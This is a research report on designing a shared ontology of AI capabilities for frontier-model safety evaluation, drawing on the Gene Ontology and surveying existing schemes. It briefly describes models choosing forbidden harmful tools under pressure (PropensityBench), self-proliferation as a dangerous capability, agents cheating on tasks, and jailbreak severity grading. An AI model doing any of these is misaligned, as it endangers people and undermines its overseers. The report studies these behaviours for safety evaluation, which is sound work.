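One study tested six families of models on four propensities, including risk aversion and a tendency to answer questions beyond their knowledge. Capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) has since extended the method to more propensities.

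Evaluators need to separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. If a model refuses a task and the evaluator records this as inability, the record will be wrong as soon as a user gets around the refusal. And a model that breaks into every network it is told to attack may never attack one unprompted. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues separated the two by using easy questions, so that failures would reflect the model's tendencies. This works for risk aversion, but it would miss a model that cheats only when a task is too hard for it.

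Risk, such as the expected harm in Google DeepMind's thresholds, can change while the model stays the same. For example, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* stresses that a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor its use, filter its outputs or withdraw it. If the ontology's terms included risk grades, curators would then have to regrade the model even with no new test results.

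### Whose capability is it?

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens and gives a score to every possible next token. They treat the rest as background conditions: the software that cuts text into tokens, the rule for choosing among the scores, any hidden instructions and any content filters. This boundary is a convention, and they suggest adjusting it by counting whatever stays fixed across all evaluations as part of the model. Elaborate scaffolding that chains many model calls together effectively creates a new model. The distinction matters for safeguards because a perfect filter that blocked every harmful output would remove the harmful capability from the filtered system, but not from the model inside it or from a stolen copy of the weights.

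BFO's account treats bare weights differently. Merrell and colleagues hold that abstract things such as algorithms have no capabilities, because a capability must belong to something physical. A set of weights is probably information in BFO's sense, like the text of *Moby Dick*, which can exist in many copies. If so, only a computer running the weights has capabilities. A database could usually ignore this distinction, as long as each annotation recorded what was running.

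Groups can have capabilities that their members lack. In a military example from Merrell and colleagues, one soldier can operate targeting equipment and another can operate missiles, but they can shoot down an aircraft only together. The same may be true of a team of AI agents, so software shouldn't copy a team's annotations to each agent. It also shouldn't copy the agents' annotations to the team, since ten capable agents may overwrite one another's work.

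A capability can also belong to a person using a model. Harding and Sharadin point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that couldn't create it alone.

### Uplift needs a user and a baseline

Uplift is a relation between a model, a user and a baseline, for a given activity. One simple measure is the user's success rate with the model minus their success rate with the baseline tools. Suppose novice programmers write valid reproduction tests for 10% of bugs with web search, 40% with last year's model and 60% with Heron. Experienced programmers do so for 75% with web search and 80% with Heron. Heron's uplift is then 50 percentage points for novices over web search, 20 points for novices over last year's model, and 5 points for experienced programmers over web search.

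A record of uplift needs the success rates with and without the model, because the same ratio can describe very different results. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices with access to frontier models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with only internet search. A fourfold gain could mean going from 5% to 20% or from 20% to 80%.

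The same paper proposes six attributes for describing the user, each with four or five tiers:

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Prompts a model through existing interfaces | Redefines what experts think possible |
| Prior knowledge of the domain | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery |
| Organizational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution that preserves its knowledge |
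| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, sustained facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $10 million or more |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Six months or more |

Testers need all six because users who look equally capable overall may need different help. The paper's two worked profiles would both fit the label "moderately capable actor". One is a criminal group of five people who have some money and technical skill, know little about their target and want results within a week. A test for this group should measure whether the model fills gaps in their knowledge over several sessions. The other is a trained scientist who works alone for months on a small budget. The scientist would gain more from help with planning, so a trial for this profile should recruit experts.

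Developers' policies seldom describe the actor in this much detail. Of the twelve that the paper surveyed in April 2026, the one from Magic, a start-up, was unusually specific in describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. The policies from Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA described no actor.

The tiers aren't yet easy to apply consistently. The paper says its scientist has little experience with AI beyond consumer interfaces, which fits the lowest tier of technical sophistication, but puts the scientist in the second. It calls the criminals' fluency with AI "intermediate", the name of the second tier, but puts them in the third. Curators would need clear examples and a second reader. They would also have to record the baseline separately, because none of the six attributes covers it.

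### How much should one term cover?

Some existing classifications of AI capabilities count each task as one capability, while others count each general ability or each step in a threat model. This choice determines what a recorded result can predict.

A result on a single task predicts little beyond how the model will do on the same task in the same setup. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) suggests a larger unit, the "capability slice", a group of test items that share relevant conditions. A model's capability is then its consistent pattern of behaviour across one or more slices. This definition helps evaluators avoid reading too much into one failure, which might come from ambiguous wording or a fault in the scoring software.

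*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) adds a minimum probability of success within a fixed computing budget, to exclude lucky guesses. But the minimum may have to be very low for dangerous activities. An attacker whose model succeeds 3% of the time has a 95% chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰).

General abilities, such as reasoning, are better for predicting results on unfamiliar tasks. Researchers used to infer them from the scores of many test-takers, so the estimates depended on who else took the test. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues build on a newer method by Zhou and colleagues, in which a language model rates what level of each ability a task requires. Researchers then estimate a tested model's level from how its success rate falls as the required level rises. These estimates would help with a threat that nobody has a test for yet. They are less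 useful for judging whether a model can complete a particular dangerous project, which may depend on one obscure piece of know-how. A regulator also couldn't easily say what a model with "reasoning at level 4" can do.

Steps in a threat model are closest to what policymakers care about. Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, for instance, divides a cyberattack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. A result for one stage shows whether a model could remove a bottleneck there. But security experts derived the stages from past attacks by people, and an AI model might find a route that skips some of them. Failures also accumulate, so a model that completes each of seven independent stages 90% of the time completes all seven only 48% of the time. The true figure could be higher if the model can retry, or lower if small errors in early stages cause trouble later.

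The best unit for a term is therefore an activity, broader than any one test but narrow enough that success on one test of it predicts success on another. There is a little evidence that results at this level carry over to new settings. In an exploratory experiment on software that judges whether a text is positive or negative, *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) found that tests of eight narrow capabilities predicted accuracy in new domains better than the baselines did. Researchers could still compute general abilities from the recorded results and link activities to the steps of a threat model. If the threat model changed, curators would update the links but not the terms.

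### The Cognitive Atlas

Psychologists have had much the same problem with human minds. In papers on the brain, "working memory" can mean holding information in mind, manipulating it, or remembering aspects of a task that change over time. The Cognitive Atlas, a collaborative project led by the Stanford psychologist Russell Poldrack, is an attempt to resolve this ambiguity and the closest precedent for an ontology of AI capabilities. *The cognitive atlas* (2011) introduced it as a knowledge base of mental processes and the tasks researchers use to measure them.

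The Atlas lists mental processes and tasks separately. Its "measured by" relation is designed to link a mental process to a specific comparison within a task. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the ink colour of printed words, some of which spell a different colour. Their speed partly reflects how fast they can see and speak, but the difference in speed between mismatched and matching words may measure how they process conflict. Psychologists can agree on what the Stroop task is and still dispute what it measures, and the Atlas's designers chose to record such disputes rather than wait for consensus. They also planned a family tree of tasks, in which a variant becomes a new task when researchers can no longer pool its data with the original's.

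Both ideas would suit AI. A tester could give Heron the code with and without the bug reports and compare the results. If they were the same, Heron would probably be relying on something other than the reports, such as its memory of the programs. The family tree would help because developers often revise benchmarks, and readers need to know which scores they can still compare.

Other researchers have built on the Atlas. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* searched the labels of 54,000 brain maps for the Atlas's concepts, when it described more than 800 concepts and 700 tasks. *The Experiment Factory*, a system for running behavioural experiments, lets researchers look up experiments by the concepts they are meant to measure. Upkeep may be a problem, though. The copy on BioPortal's *Cognitive Atlas Ontology* page dates from February 2021,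 although the project's own website could be more current.

The Atlas hasn't ended the confusion over names. According to *Apples and oranges*, neuroscientists still apply the same label to different experimental comparisons and different labels to the same one. The Atlas's entries also don't always follow its design. *Interdisciplinary perspectives on the development, integration, and application of cognitive ontologies* quotes an entry that says a "pattern comparison task" measures "processing capacity" but specifies no comparison.

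A deeper criticism is that its categories may be wrong. *Revealing Relationships Among Cognitive Functions Using Functional Connectivity* objects that most relations in such atlases come from psychologists' common sense and too few from data. Even memory and language, which researchers have long studied separately, are hard to separate. Piai, Madan and Francken (2025), in *Language and/or memory*, discuss three people with severe amnesia who named fewer pictures correctly than healthy people did, and patients with a progressive language disorder who did worse on memory tests, even nonverbal ones. Maps of the brain activity associated with the two domains partly overlap, with a correlation of 0.37. Piai and colleagues conclude that more data won't settle the matter without clearer concepts. *How to build a cognitive ontology* argues for organising such ontologies around tasks, because the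 meaning of a concept like "memory" depends on the context.

AI researchers are better placed to check their categories because they can run identical copies of a model on thousands of test items and change one condition at a time. If two tests supposedly measure the same activity but models that do well on one often do badly on the other, curators should consider splitting the term. This check needs at least two tests for each term. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* similarly required each mental process to appear in several studies. Curators would have to repeat the check because new models arrive every few months.

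### What a term definition needs

The toy term "writing a reproduction test" had only an identifier, a name, a definition and two relations. To be usable by two laboratories that have never spoken to each other, it would need more:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and name | TOY:3, writing a reproduction test |
| Definition | Writing a test that fails because of a reported bug, as a step in resolving that bug |
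| Starting point | A written bug report and the program's code, without the correction |
| Condition for success | The test fails on the faulty program and passes on the corrected one |
| Sign of an attempt | The test checks something else if the report describes a different bug, and the same thing if someone only rewords the report |
| Exclusions | Locating the faulty code (TOY:5); answering questions about testing (knowledge); writing tests unasked (propensity) |
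| Possible bearers | A model in a stated setup, a team of agents, or a person using a model |
| Relations | is_a TOY:2 (writing a test); part_of TOY:6 (resolving a reported bug), with no inference that the bearer can do the whole |
| Measured by | At least two independent sets of bugs, each comparing results with and without the report |

The condition for success must require the test to pass on the corrected program. Otherwise, Heron could score 100% by writing tests that always fail.

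The definition of a capability sets no minimum success rate, because a software company might be satisfied with 80% while a policy on a dangerous activity might require action at 3%. The annotation gives the success rate, so readers can apply their own thresholds to the same record.

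## What do existing classifications of AI capabilities provide?

Researchers, companies and international bodies have already classified what AI can do. Their schemes provide more than a thousand named tasks, scales for general abilities, vocabularies for describing risks and a short list of dangerous capabilities, but none records the evidence for each model and capability. Linking the schemes to one another and to developers' policies would help people find related results. However, it wouldn't supply the missing evidence, and it would often hide how much two categories differ.

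### The Intelligence Task Ontology

*A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks* (Blagec, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes the Intelligence Task Ontology (ITO), which was built to let researchers study how fast AI improves at different kinds of task. It is probably the closest scheme in design to the Gene Ontology. Its unit is the "AI process", meaning anything an AI system can carry out at least in part. Version 1.0 has 1,100 of these under 16 broad headings. As in the Gene Ontology, a process can have more than one parent, so answering questions about images falls under both vision and language. Each result links a model, a dataset and a process. For example, one entry gives the language model DeBERTa-1.5B's score on a dataset for working out which sense of a word a sentence uses.

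Two curators spent several months sorting the tasks and cleaning the data. The raw records used more than 800 names for performance measures, with over 60 variants for some measures. Software can't compare two scores until somebody has established that they measure the same thing.

ITO took 26,495 benchmark results from Papers With Code, a website that collected them through automatic extraction and volunteers' contributions, so the team did not have to read all 7,649 papers the results came from. Blagec and colleagues argue that starting from existing benchmarks also gives good coverage. That may be true for public AI research, but ITO would leave out any dangerous activity that has no published benchmark.

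ITO's team had planned to keep the ontology current by periodically importing new results from Papers With Code, which closed in 2025. Version 1.0 has no results from after August 2021, and it is unclear whether anyone still maintains ITO.

The classification can still be used if Papers With Code closes, because the team released it as a single file under an open licence. Finding a new source of results would be harder. When Blagec and colleagues looked for alternatives in 2021, the two best candidates both drew on Papers With Code. One no longer seemed active, and the other didn't offer its data for download. An ontology of dangerous capabilities would have the same problem if it took its results from one company's website. GO is safer because its curators work from published papers, which don't disappear when a database closes.

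### Scales for general abilities

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. They compare AI with people on nine scales, including language, vision and social interaction, each with five levels. Experts judge which level the best current systems have reached. These ratings are useful to a ministry that wants to know how AI might affect jobs or schools, but they can't show what a particular model can do because they describe AI in general.

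ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), the method that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues built on, does rate individual models. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) defines its 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes, which can make any task harder. Each scale runs from 0, for a task that doesn't need the ability, to 5 or more. A rubric describes each level and gives three examples.

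Every test item gets a rating on every scale. In a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest in their preprint of the same title (2025) that this puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The team had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and then worked towards a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good, slightly higher than the people's initial agreement with one another (0.83).

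To compute a model's profile, the team runs the model on the items and scores each scale separately. For knowledge of the natural sciences, for example, they group the items by level and exclude any item that rates higher on another scale, since a model might fail it for an unrelated reason. They then fit a falling S-shaped curve to the success rates. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, 3,785 items remained and the ability was 4.3.

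This number depends much less on the choice of test than an ordinary score does. Llama got 62% of those items right. If somebody added copies of the hardest items to the test, its score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

Profiles can also explain puzzling results. One of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, although both are meant to test mathematical reasoning. The model's ability in quantitative reasoning is 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem demands about 2, whereas the hard OlymMATH problems demand 4 or even 5 on some scales. Some benchmarks measure something other than what their names suggest. Zhou and colleagues found that MedCalcBench, which is meant to test medical calculation, mainly tests whether a model can pick out details from the text it is given.

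The team trains a simple statistical program for each model to estimate its chance of success on an item from the item's ratings and how easy the answer is to guess. Given one item that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the program gives the first a higher chance about 84% of the time on tasks like those in the training data, where guessing would give 50%. The figure falls to 81% for new kinds of task and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. A language model that the team trained on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones (79%).

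This is accurate enough to help evaluators choose what to test next, but probably not to show that a model is below a dangerous threshold. On new benchmarks, the predictions got worse mainly for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Today's leading models are reasoning models. The strongest of the 15 models in the study, OpenAI's o1, got 84% of the items right, so the battery probably has too few hard items to find the limits of current models. The battery also consists of text questions, whereas a cyberattack takes many steps and tools.

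Zhou and colleagues invite others to add harder levels and new scales, including scales for safety. The project's website, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, describes the battery as a community effort started by researchers at Cambridge, Microsoft and Princeton.

### Vocabularies of risk

Other schemes describe how organisations use AI and what could go wrong. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), which they created to help companies document high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. A companion, the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR), supplies lists of terms for AIRO. Both are now part of the Data Privacy Vocabulary, which a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body, maintains by consensus. AIRO and VAIR cover AI systems with a particular use,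 such as filtering job applications. They leave out the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the models that frontier safety policies address.

Golpaygani, Pandit and Lewis's *VAIR (Vocabulary of AI Risks)*, an unofficial draft, has 21 lists, one of them for AI capabilities. Each entry has an identifier, a label, a definition and a broader term, but this form doesn't guarantee that the definition is useful. In the list of purposes, "Detecting Lies" is defined only as "detecting lies", so a tester couldn't tell from the entry what would count as success. Decisions to end someone's employment contract appear twice in the same list.

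IBM's tool AI Atlas Nexus, formerly called Risk Atlas Nexus, comes with nine existing classifications of risk and links them (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, *Risk Atlas Nexus*, 2026). When a user describes a planned application, such as a chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms, a language model suggests risks from one of the classifications for the user to review. The tool also shows related risks, safeguards and benchmarks.

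The tool's underlying ontology also has a class for capabilities. IBM's *Capability* distinguishes a capability from a system's purpose, the tasks the system performs in use and the technical means that provide the capability. Curators can record that an AI system or agent has a capability and attach documentation to the capability. For a large language model, however, the listed relation is that it *requires* a capability, not that it has one. The class has no field for the evidence, the setup or the success rate. An entry for Heron, which wrote valid tests for 41 of 50 bugs, would therefore look the same as the entry for a model that succeeded on only one bug.

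### Lists of dangerous capabilities

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) name 30 dangerous capabilities: eight in biology, eight in chemistry, seven in cyberattacks and seven in self-proliferation (a model copying and sustaining itself without permission). They also give the total as 50, perhaps because each cyber entry is a broad tactic that includes several techniques. They adapted the biology and chemistry lists from an existing test of hazardous knowledge and took the cyber entries from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. They found no established list for self-proliferation, so they devised one by analogy with the behaviour of living things.

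The entries vary a lot in breadth. "Reverse Genetics" is a laboratory method, while "Bioweapons & Bioterrorism" is a whole subject. All four domains include avoiding detection or defences, under slightly different names. Curators of an ontology would probably define it once and add a narrower term for each domain.

PropensityBench measures a model's propensity to choose harmful tools, not whether it has any of these capabilities. Each test offers the model a safe tool and a forbidden, harmful one. Both are simulated, so the model can call the harmful tool without having the skill it simulates. The safe tool always returns an error, while a series of messages puts the model under growing pressure to finish the task. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% for choosing harmful tools, which rose to 59.3% when the tools had harmless-sounding names, even though the warnings about them stayed the same.

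The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website from the security company Gray Swan, comes closer to a record for each model. It has reports on 78 models and covers 17 benchmarks in nine areas of risk. But the benchmarks it features most prominently measure how well safeguards resist attack and how often AI agents cheat. The safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, have a 1.4% chance of failing in a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons. This figure doesn't show how much the model could help if somebody removed the safeguards. Outsiders also can't inspect the test items behind a score, because Gray Swan keeps them private so that developers don't train on them.

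| Scheme | Unit | Size | Evidence it holds | Maintainer | Last known update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITO | AI process | 1,100 processes; 26,495 results | Published benchmark scores, by model | Medical University of Vienna | 2021 |
| OECD indicators | Human ability | 9 scales with 5 levels | Experts' judgement of AI in general | OECD | 2025 |
| ADeLe | Level of an ability | 18 scales; 16,108 rated items | Test results for 15 models | Researchers at Cambridge, Microsoft and Princeton | April 2026 |
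| AIRO and VAIR | Use of AI and its risks | 21 lists in VAIR | Legal sources for some terms; no test results | W3C community group | 2026 |
| AI Atlas Nexus | Risk, with a class for capabilities | 9 risk taxonomies | Links to documents and benchmarks | IBM | 2026 |
| PropensityBench | Dangerous capability | 30 in 4 domains; 5,874 test cases | Models' choices between simulated tools | Scale AI and university researchers | November 2025 |
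| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Area of risk | 9 areas; 17 benchmarks | Gray Swan's own results for 78 models | Gray Swan | November 2026 |

ITO links each result to one model and one task, which is nearly the right structure, but its results are benchmark scores for public research tasks. The Frontier Hazard Tracker has recent results on dangerous topics but groups them by risk. An evaluator would still have to collect the original reports to find out what evidence there is that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a hardened network.

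### A scale for safeguard failures

Developers have also tried to agree on a scale without first agreeing on categories. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed a way to grade jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The grade reflects the gain in capability, the scope of the jailbreak and how easy it is to use. The proposal resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic had published an early draft of its own severity framework in mid-2026, developed with partners in its Glasswing security project.

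A shared scale could help companies decide which jailbreaks to fix first. It isn't an ontology, because a grade doesn't identify a capability. A jailbreak that unlocks help with cyberattacks could get the same grade as one that unlocks help with chemistry. The scale also may not work well without shared definitions, because companies must decide what to compare a gain in capability with before they can grade it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the choice of baseline as an open question that common practices might help to resolve.

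### Would mapping be enough?

Somebody could map the existing schemes and policies to one another instead of building a new ontology. A mapping records how a term in one scheme relates to a term in another. This would take less work, and everyone could keep their own definitions. IBM already does this for its nine risk taxonomies. A user who looks up "confabulation", the US standards agency's term for when an AI model makes things up, can see the related risks in other classifications.

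IBM records its mappings in a format called the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM), which biomedical researchers and others published in 2022. An SSSOM file is a table with one mapping in each row. A row gives the two terms, the relation between them and the justification, such as a curator's judgement or a match between names. Optional columns hold details such as the author, the date and the version of each scheme. IBM's capability class has fields for five relations, which come from a web standard for vocabularies:

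- *Exact*: people can use the two terms interchangeably for a wide range of purposes.
- *Close*: people can use them interchangeably for some purposes.
- *Broad*: the second term is broader than the first.
- *Narrow*: the second term is narrower than the first.
- *Related*: the terms have some other association.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have thresholds for known biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's High threshold concerns help with creating a known threat. Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons concerns help with making or obtaining a weapon, and with deploying it. Leaving aside the actor and the amount of help, a curator can look for cases that fit only one of these descriptions.

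Suppose a model helps people make a weapon but leaves them unable to deploy it. That fits OpenAI's description but not Anthropic's, so Anthropic's can't be the broader category. Another model might help people obtain and deploy an existing weapon without helping them make one. That fits only Anthropic's description, so OpenAI's can't be the broader category either. The two still overlap, because a model that helped with every step would fit both. "Exact", "broad" and "narrow" are therefore wrong, and "close" would invite readers to treat a finding about one threshold as a finding about the other. This leaves "related" (the identifiers below are invented, as the companies don't issue any):

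| SSSOM column | Entry |
|---|---|
| subject_id | openai:bio-chem-high |
| predicate_id | skos:relatedMatch |
| object_id | anthropic:non-novel-weapons |
| mapping_justification | Manual curation |
| subject_source_version | Preparedness Framework 2 |
| object_source_version | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 |
| comment | They overlap. Only the first covers making a weapon without deploying it; only the second covers obtaining one. |

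The most useful information is in the comment, which software can't easily use. A curator could add an "overlaps with" relation, but that wouldn't specify which part the two categories share.

When two categories partly overlap, a score in one may reveal little about performance in the other. Suppose laboratory A's category "bug fixing" covers 40 test tasks, laboratory B's category "code maintenance" covers 50, and 20 tasks belong to both. The AI system Heron solves 30 of A's 40 tasks. Only 20 of A's tasks fall outside B's category, so Heron must have solved between 10 and 20 of the shared tasks. Nobody has tested it on B's other 30 tasks, so its success rate in B's category could be anywhere from 20% (10 of 50) to 100%. If A had published the result for each task, B could look up the 20 shared ones and test Heron only on the remaining 30.

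Broad headings are easy to map across frameworks but don't help much. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member's framework identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Yet OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe tasks, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on expected harm, and Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold.

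The number of mappings also grows quickly as policies are added. METR's comparison covers twelve policies, and mapping every pair would take 66 sets of mappings (12 × 11 ÷ 2). Each time a company revised its policy, curators would have to recheck 11 of them. They couldn't save work by chaining mappings, because if one category overlaps a second and the second overlaps a third, the first and third may have nothing in common. If each policy were mapped to a shared ontology instead, curators would need only twelve sets, and a revision would affect one.

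The shared terms would have to be narrower than the policies' categories, or most mappings would again be only "related". If making, obtaining and deploying a weapon each had its own term, curators could describe the tasks in both companies' thresholds exactly, and record the actor and the amount of help separately. Evidence that a model helps people deploy a weapon would then be relevant to Anthropic's threshold but not to OpenAI's.

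## How do biomedical consortia write and maintain their terms?

If developers' policies are to share a set of narrower terms, someone has to write and maintain those terms. The Gene Ontology (GO) has done this for biology since 1998. Anyone can propose a GO term, ontology editors decide whether to add it, and curators at many separate databases use accepted terms to record findings from papers. Most of this process would suit AI capabilities, but the main problem is speed. An AI version would probably need far fewer terms than GO and much more automation.

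### One term from request to release

GO recently added a term for the *basement membrane/interstitial interface* (GO:0140086), a structure in the scaffold of proteins and sugars outside cells. According to Aleksander and colleagues, GO is revising its terms for this scaffold together with the Matrisome Project, whose researchers specialise in it. Suppose a curator at a mouse database had needed the term before it existed. The usual route would have been roughly this:

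1. The curator searches GO in case the term already exists, perhaps under a synonym.
2. The curator opens a ticket in GO's public tracker. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Contributing to the ontology* requires a proposed name, a definition, a broader term to put it under and at least one reference.
3. Members of GO's annotation team discuss the ticket with the curator, and outside experts can advise.
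4. An ontology editor decides whether the request is valid and settles the wording. The editor then adds the term in an editing program, which assigns the identifier, as the Consortium's *Creating a New Ontology Term* explains.
5. Software checks the changed file for errors, such as a missing definition or one that duplicates another term's.
6. A reviewer approves the change (a step in the general workflow that AI4Curation's *ODK-AI* sets out), and the term appears in the next release.

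The software in step 5 can't check whether a definition is good. A circular definition, like the one for "Detecting Lies" in the Vocabulary of AI Risks, would pass unless another term had the same definition. If editors also write definitions in a logical form, software can infer a term's broader terms automatically. Toro, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues (2024) note in *Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)* that several biomedical ontologies place around half of their terms this way.

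Texas A&M University's *NewTermRequest (NTR) Hints*, a 2015 guide for students, warned that a request for a new GO term could take from a couple of days to several weeks. For biomedical ontologies in general, *Requesting new terms* gives a range from days to a year, depending on how often the ontology is released.

Editors decide what a term means, while annotation groups decide whether a paper shows that a particular gene product fits it. These groups belong to the consortium's member databases, such as those for yeast and flies. *A guide to best practices for Gene Ontology (GO) manual annotation* (Balakrishnan, Harris and colleagues, 2013) tells annotators to go by a term's definition rather than its name, because authors use words in different ways. An annotator for AI models who read "hardened target" in a company's report would similarly have to check whether the target met the ontology's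 definition.

In practice, the jobs of annotating data and editing terms overlap. *Empowering biological knowledgebases* (Wood, Jeffryes and colleagues, 2026) reports that curators often write new terms and even implement them. For AI, it would be wise to separate the two jobs more. If a developer's staff annotated its models and could also edit the definition of "hardened target", they could change what their own results meant.

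Experts on cyberattacks or biology may also not know how to edit an ontology. The Cell Ontology, which classifies cell types, has dealt with this problem. *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* (2025) describes how contributors fill in a form designed for the kind of change they want, or specify an edit in a simple command language, and software carries out the edit. Reviewers then see a readable summary of what changed and how it affects the classification of other cell types.

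### The OBO Foundry's principles

GO is one of more than 150 ontologies in the OBO Foundry (OBO stands for Open Biological and Biomedical Ontologies), which volunteers run so that researchers can combine ontologies from different groups. Jackson, Matentzoglu and colleagues (2021), in *OBO Foundry in 2021*, describe how the volunteers turned its principles into automatic checks. These five matter most for an ontology of AI capabilities:

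| Principle | What it asks for | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Open licence | Anyone may use the ontology if they credit it | The ontology's file and the Foundry's registry give the same approved licence |
| Defined scope | A clear subject, and content that keeps to it | The registry gives a subject; the software lists other ontologies with the same one |
| Textual definitions | Written definitions for most terms, especially the broadest | Every term has its own definition |
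| Documented users | Use by several independent people or organisations | The registry has an entry for uses |
| Named contact | One person who answers for the ontology | The registry gives a name and an email address |

In May 2021, all 175 active ontologies passed the checks for a named contact, a common file format, unique identifiers and a public place for suggestions. Only 19 passed the check for definitions, but that check is stricter than the principle, which covers only most terms. An ontology fails if a single term lacks a definition. Many ontologies also failed the licence check only because the licence details in their file and the registry didn't match. The check for users is too lenient, since an entry in the registry doesn't show that the users are independent. Jackson and colleagues accept that people still have to judge scope, users and cooperation.

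The Foundry also wants its ontologies not to overlap. *How orthogonal are the OBO Foundry ontologies?* describes the goal as a single, non-redundant system. But the 2021 software examined one ontology at a time, so it couldn't detect whether two of them had defined the same thing, and passing every check would be no evidence against duplication.

An ontology can break many of these principles and stay on the Foundry's list. The volunteers rely on publicity instead, which seems to work. They showed developers an early version of the results in 2020, and some began fixing their ontologies. Errors fell significantly between November 2019 and July 2020 among the 223 ontologies that were active throughout. There was no comparison group, so developers might have fixed some of these errors anyway.

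Publicizing an ontology does little good if nobody maintains it. When the volunteers reviewed their registry in 2018, 145 of its 201 ontologies were under active development. Developers had retired 45, five were in use but no longer changing, and for six the volunteers could find nobody responsible. The Intelligence Task Ontology may also lack a maintainer. Naming a contact would take almost no effort and would at least let users find out.

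Agreeing on such rules takes a long time. In October 2025, more than 20 years after the project began, the OBO Foundry was still preparing a table of the descriptive fields every ontology must have (OBO Foundry, 2025). A capability ontology could copy most of the rules. The open licence is the hardest to copy, because publishing some definitions or results might help an attacker.

### Fewer terms, more annotations

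GO's 1.14 million experimentally supported annotations draw on more than 185,000 papers. Curators worked through about 15,000 of those papers in the three years to July 2025, or around 5,000 a year, and the number of annotations rose by a net 138,000 over the same period. Wood and colleagues estimate that there are only 100 to 200 full-time professional biocurators worldwide, across all databases of this kind.

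Biomedical curators keep their workload manageable partly by leaving most papers out. At UniProtKB, a large protein database, curators found at most 2–3% of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, suitable for curation. The rest mostly had no information about specific genes or proteins. Curators of AI capabilities could likewise skip any report that doesn't both name the model and describe the setup.

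For many years, editors added a term to the Gene Ontology (GO) when a curator couldn't find the right one for an experiment and asked for it. This kept the ontology close to the experimental evidence, but it also produced terms that were redundant, too specific or so vague that curators used them inconsistently. One of users' most common complaints is that an analysis returns a long list of nearly identical terms.

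For the past five years, editors have put more effort into reviewing existing terms from the top down, sometimes a whole branch at a time with specialists in the field. Between November 2022 and July 2025 they added 768 terms and retired 4,173, leaving 39,906. One retired term, *histone H4 acetylation involved in response to DNA damage stimulus*, combined a chemical change and the response it was part of in a single label. GO now represents such combinations by linking separate annotations in a model of the pathway.

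AI testers would probably ask for terms like these too, such as "taking over a browser process with the content sandbox disabled". An editor should accept the activity as a term and record the disabled sandbox in the annotation's setup field. Separating the two at the start takes much less work than doing it later. When GO retired *methylated histone binding*, *acetylated histone binding* and some related terms, curators had to review more than 2,000 annotations by hand.

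### Language models as editors and curators

GO took part in an early test of whether language models could write terms. Toro and colleagues took recently added terms from ten ontologies and hid parts of each entry, such as its definition, for the models to fill in. For nine of the ontologies, editors and curators scored the definitions for accuracy from 1 to 5, without knowing which ones people had written. Human-written definitions averaged 4.33, GPT-3.5's 4.06 and GPT-4's 3.97.

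Evaluators who were confident in their scores clearly preferred the human definitions to the AI's, whereas the least confident saw no difference. Some evaluators felt that the AI was "gaslighting" them. Aleksander and colleagues conclude that the models wrote plausible definitions with subtle errors that only the more expert curators noticed. The experiment measured evaluators' confidence rather than their expertise, but either way, a non-specialist shouldn't have the final say on a definition that a model wrote.

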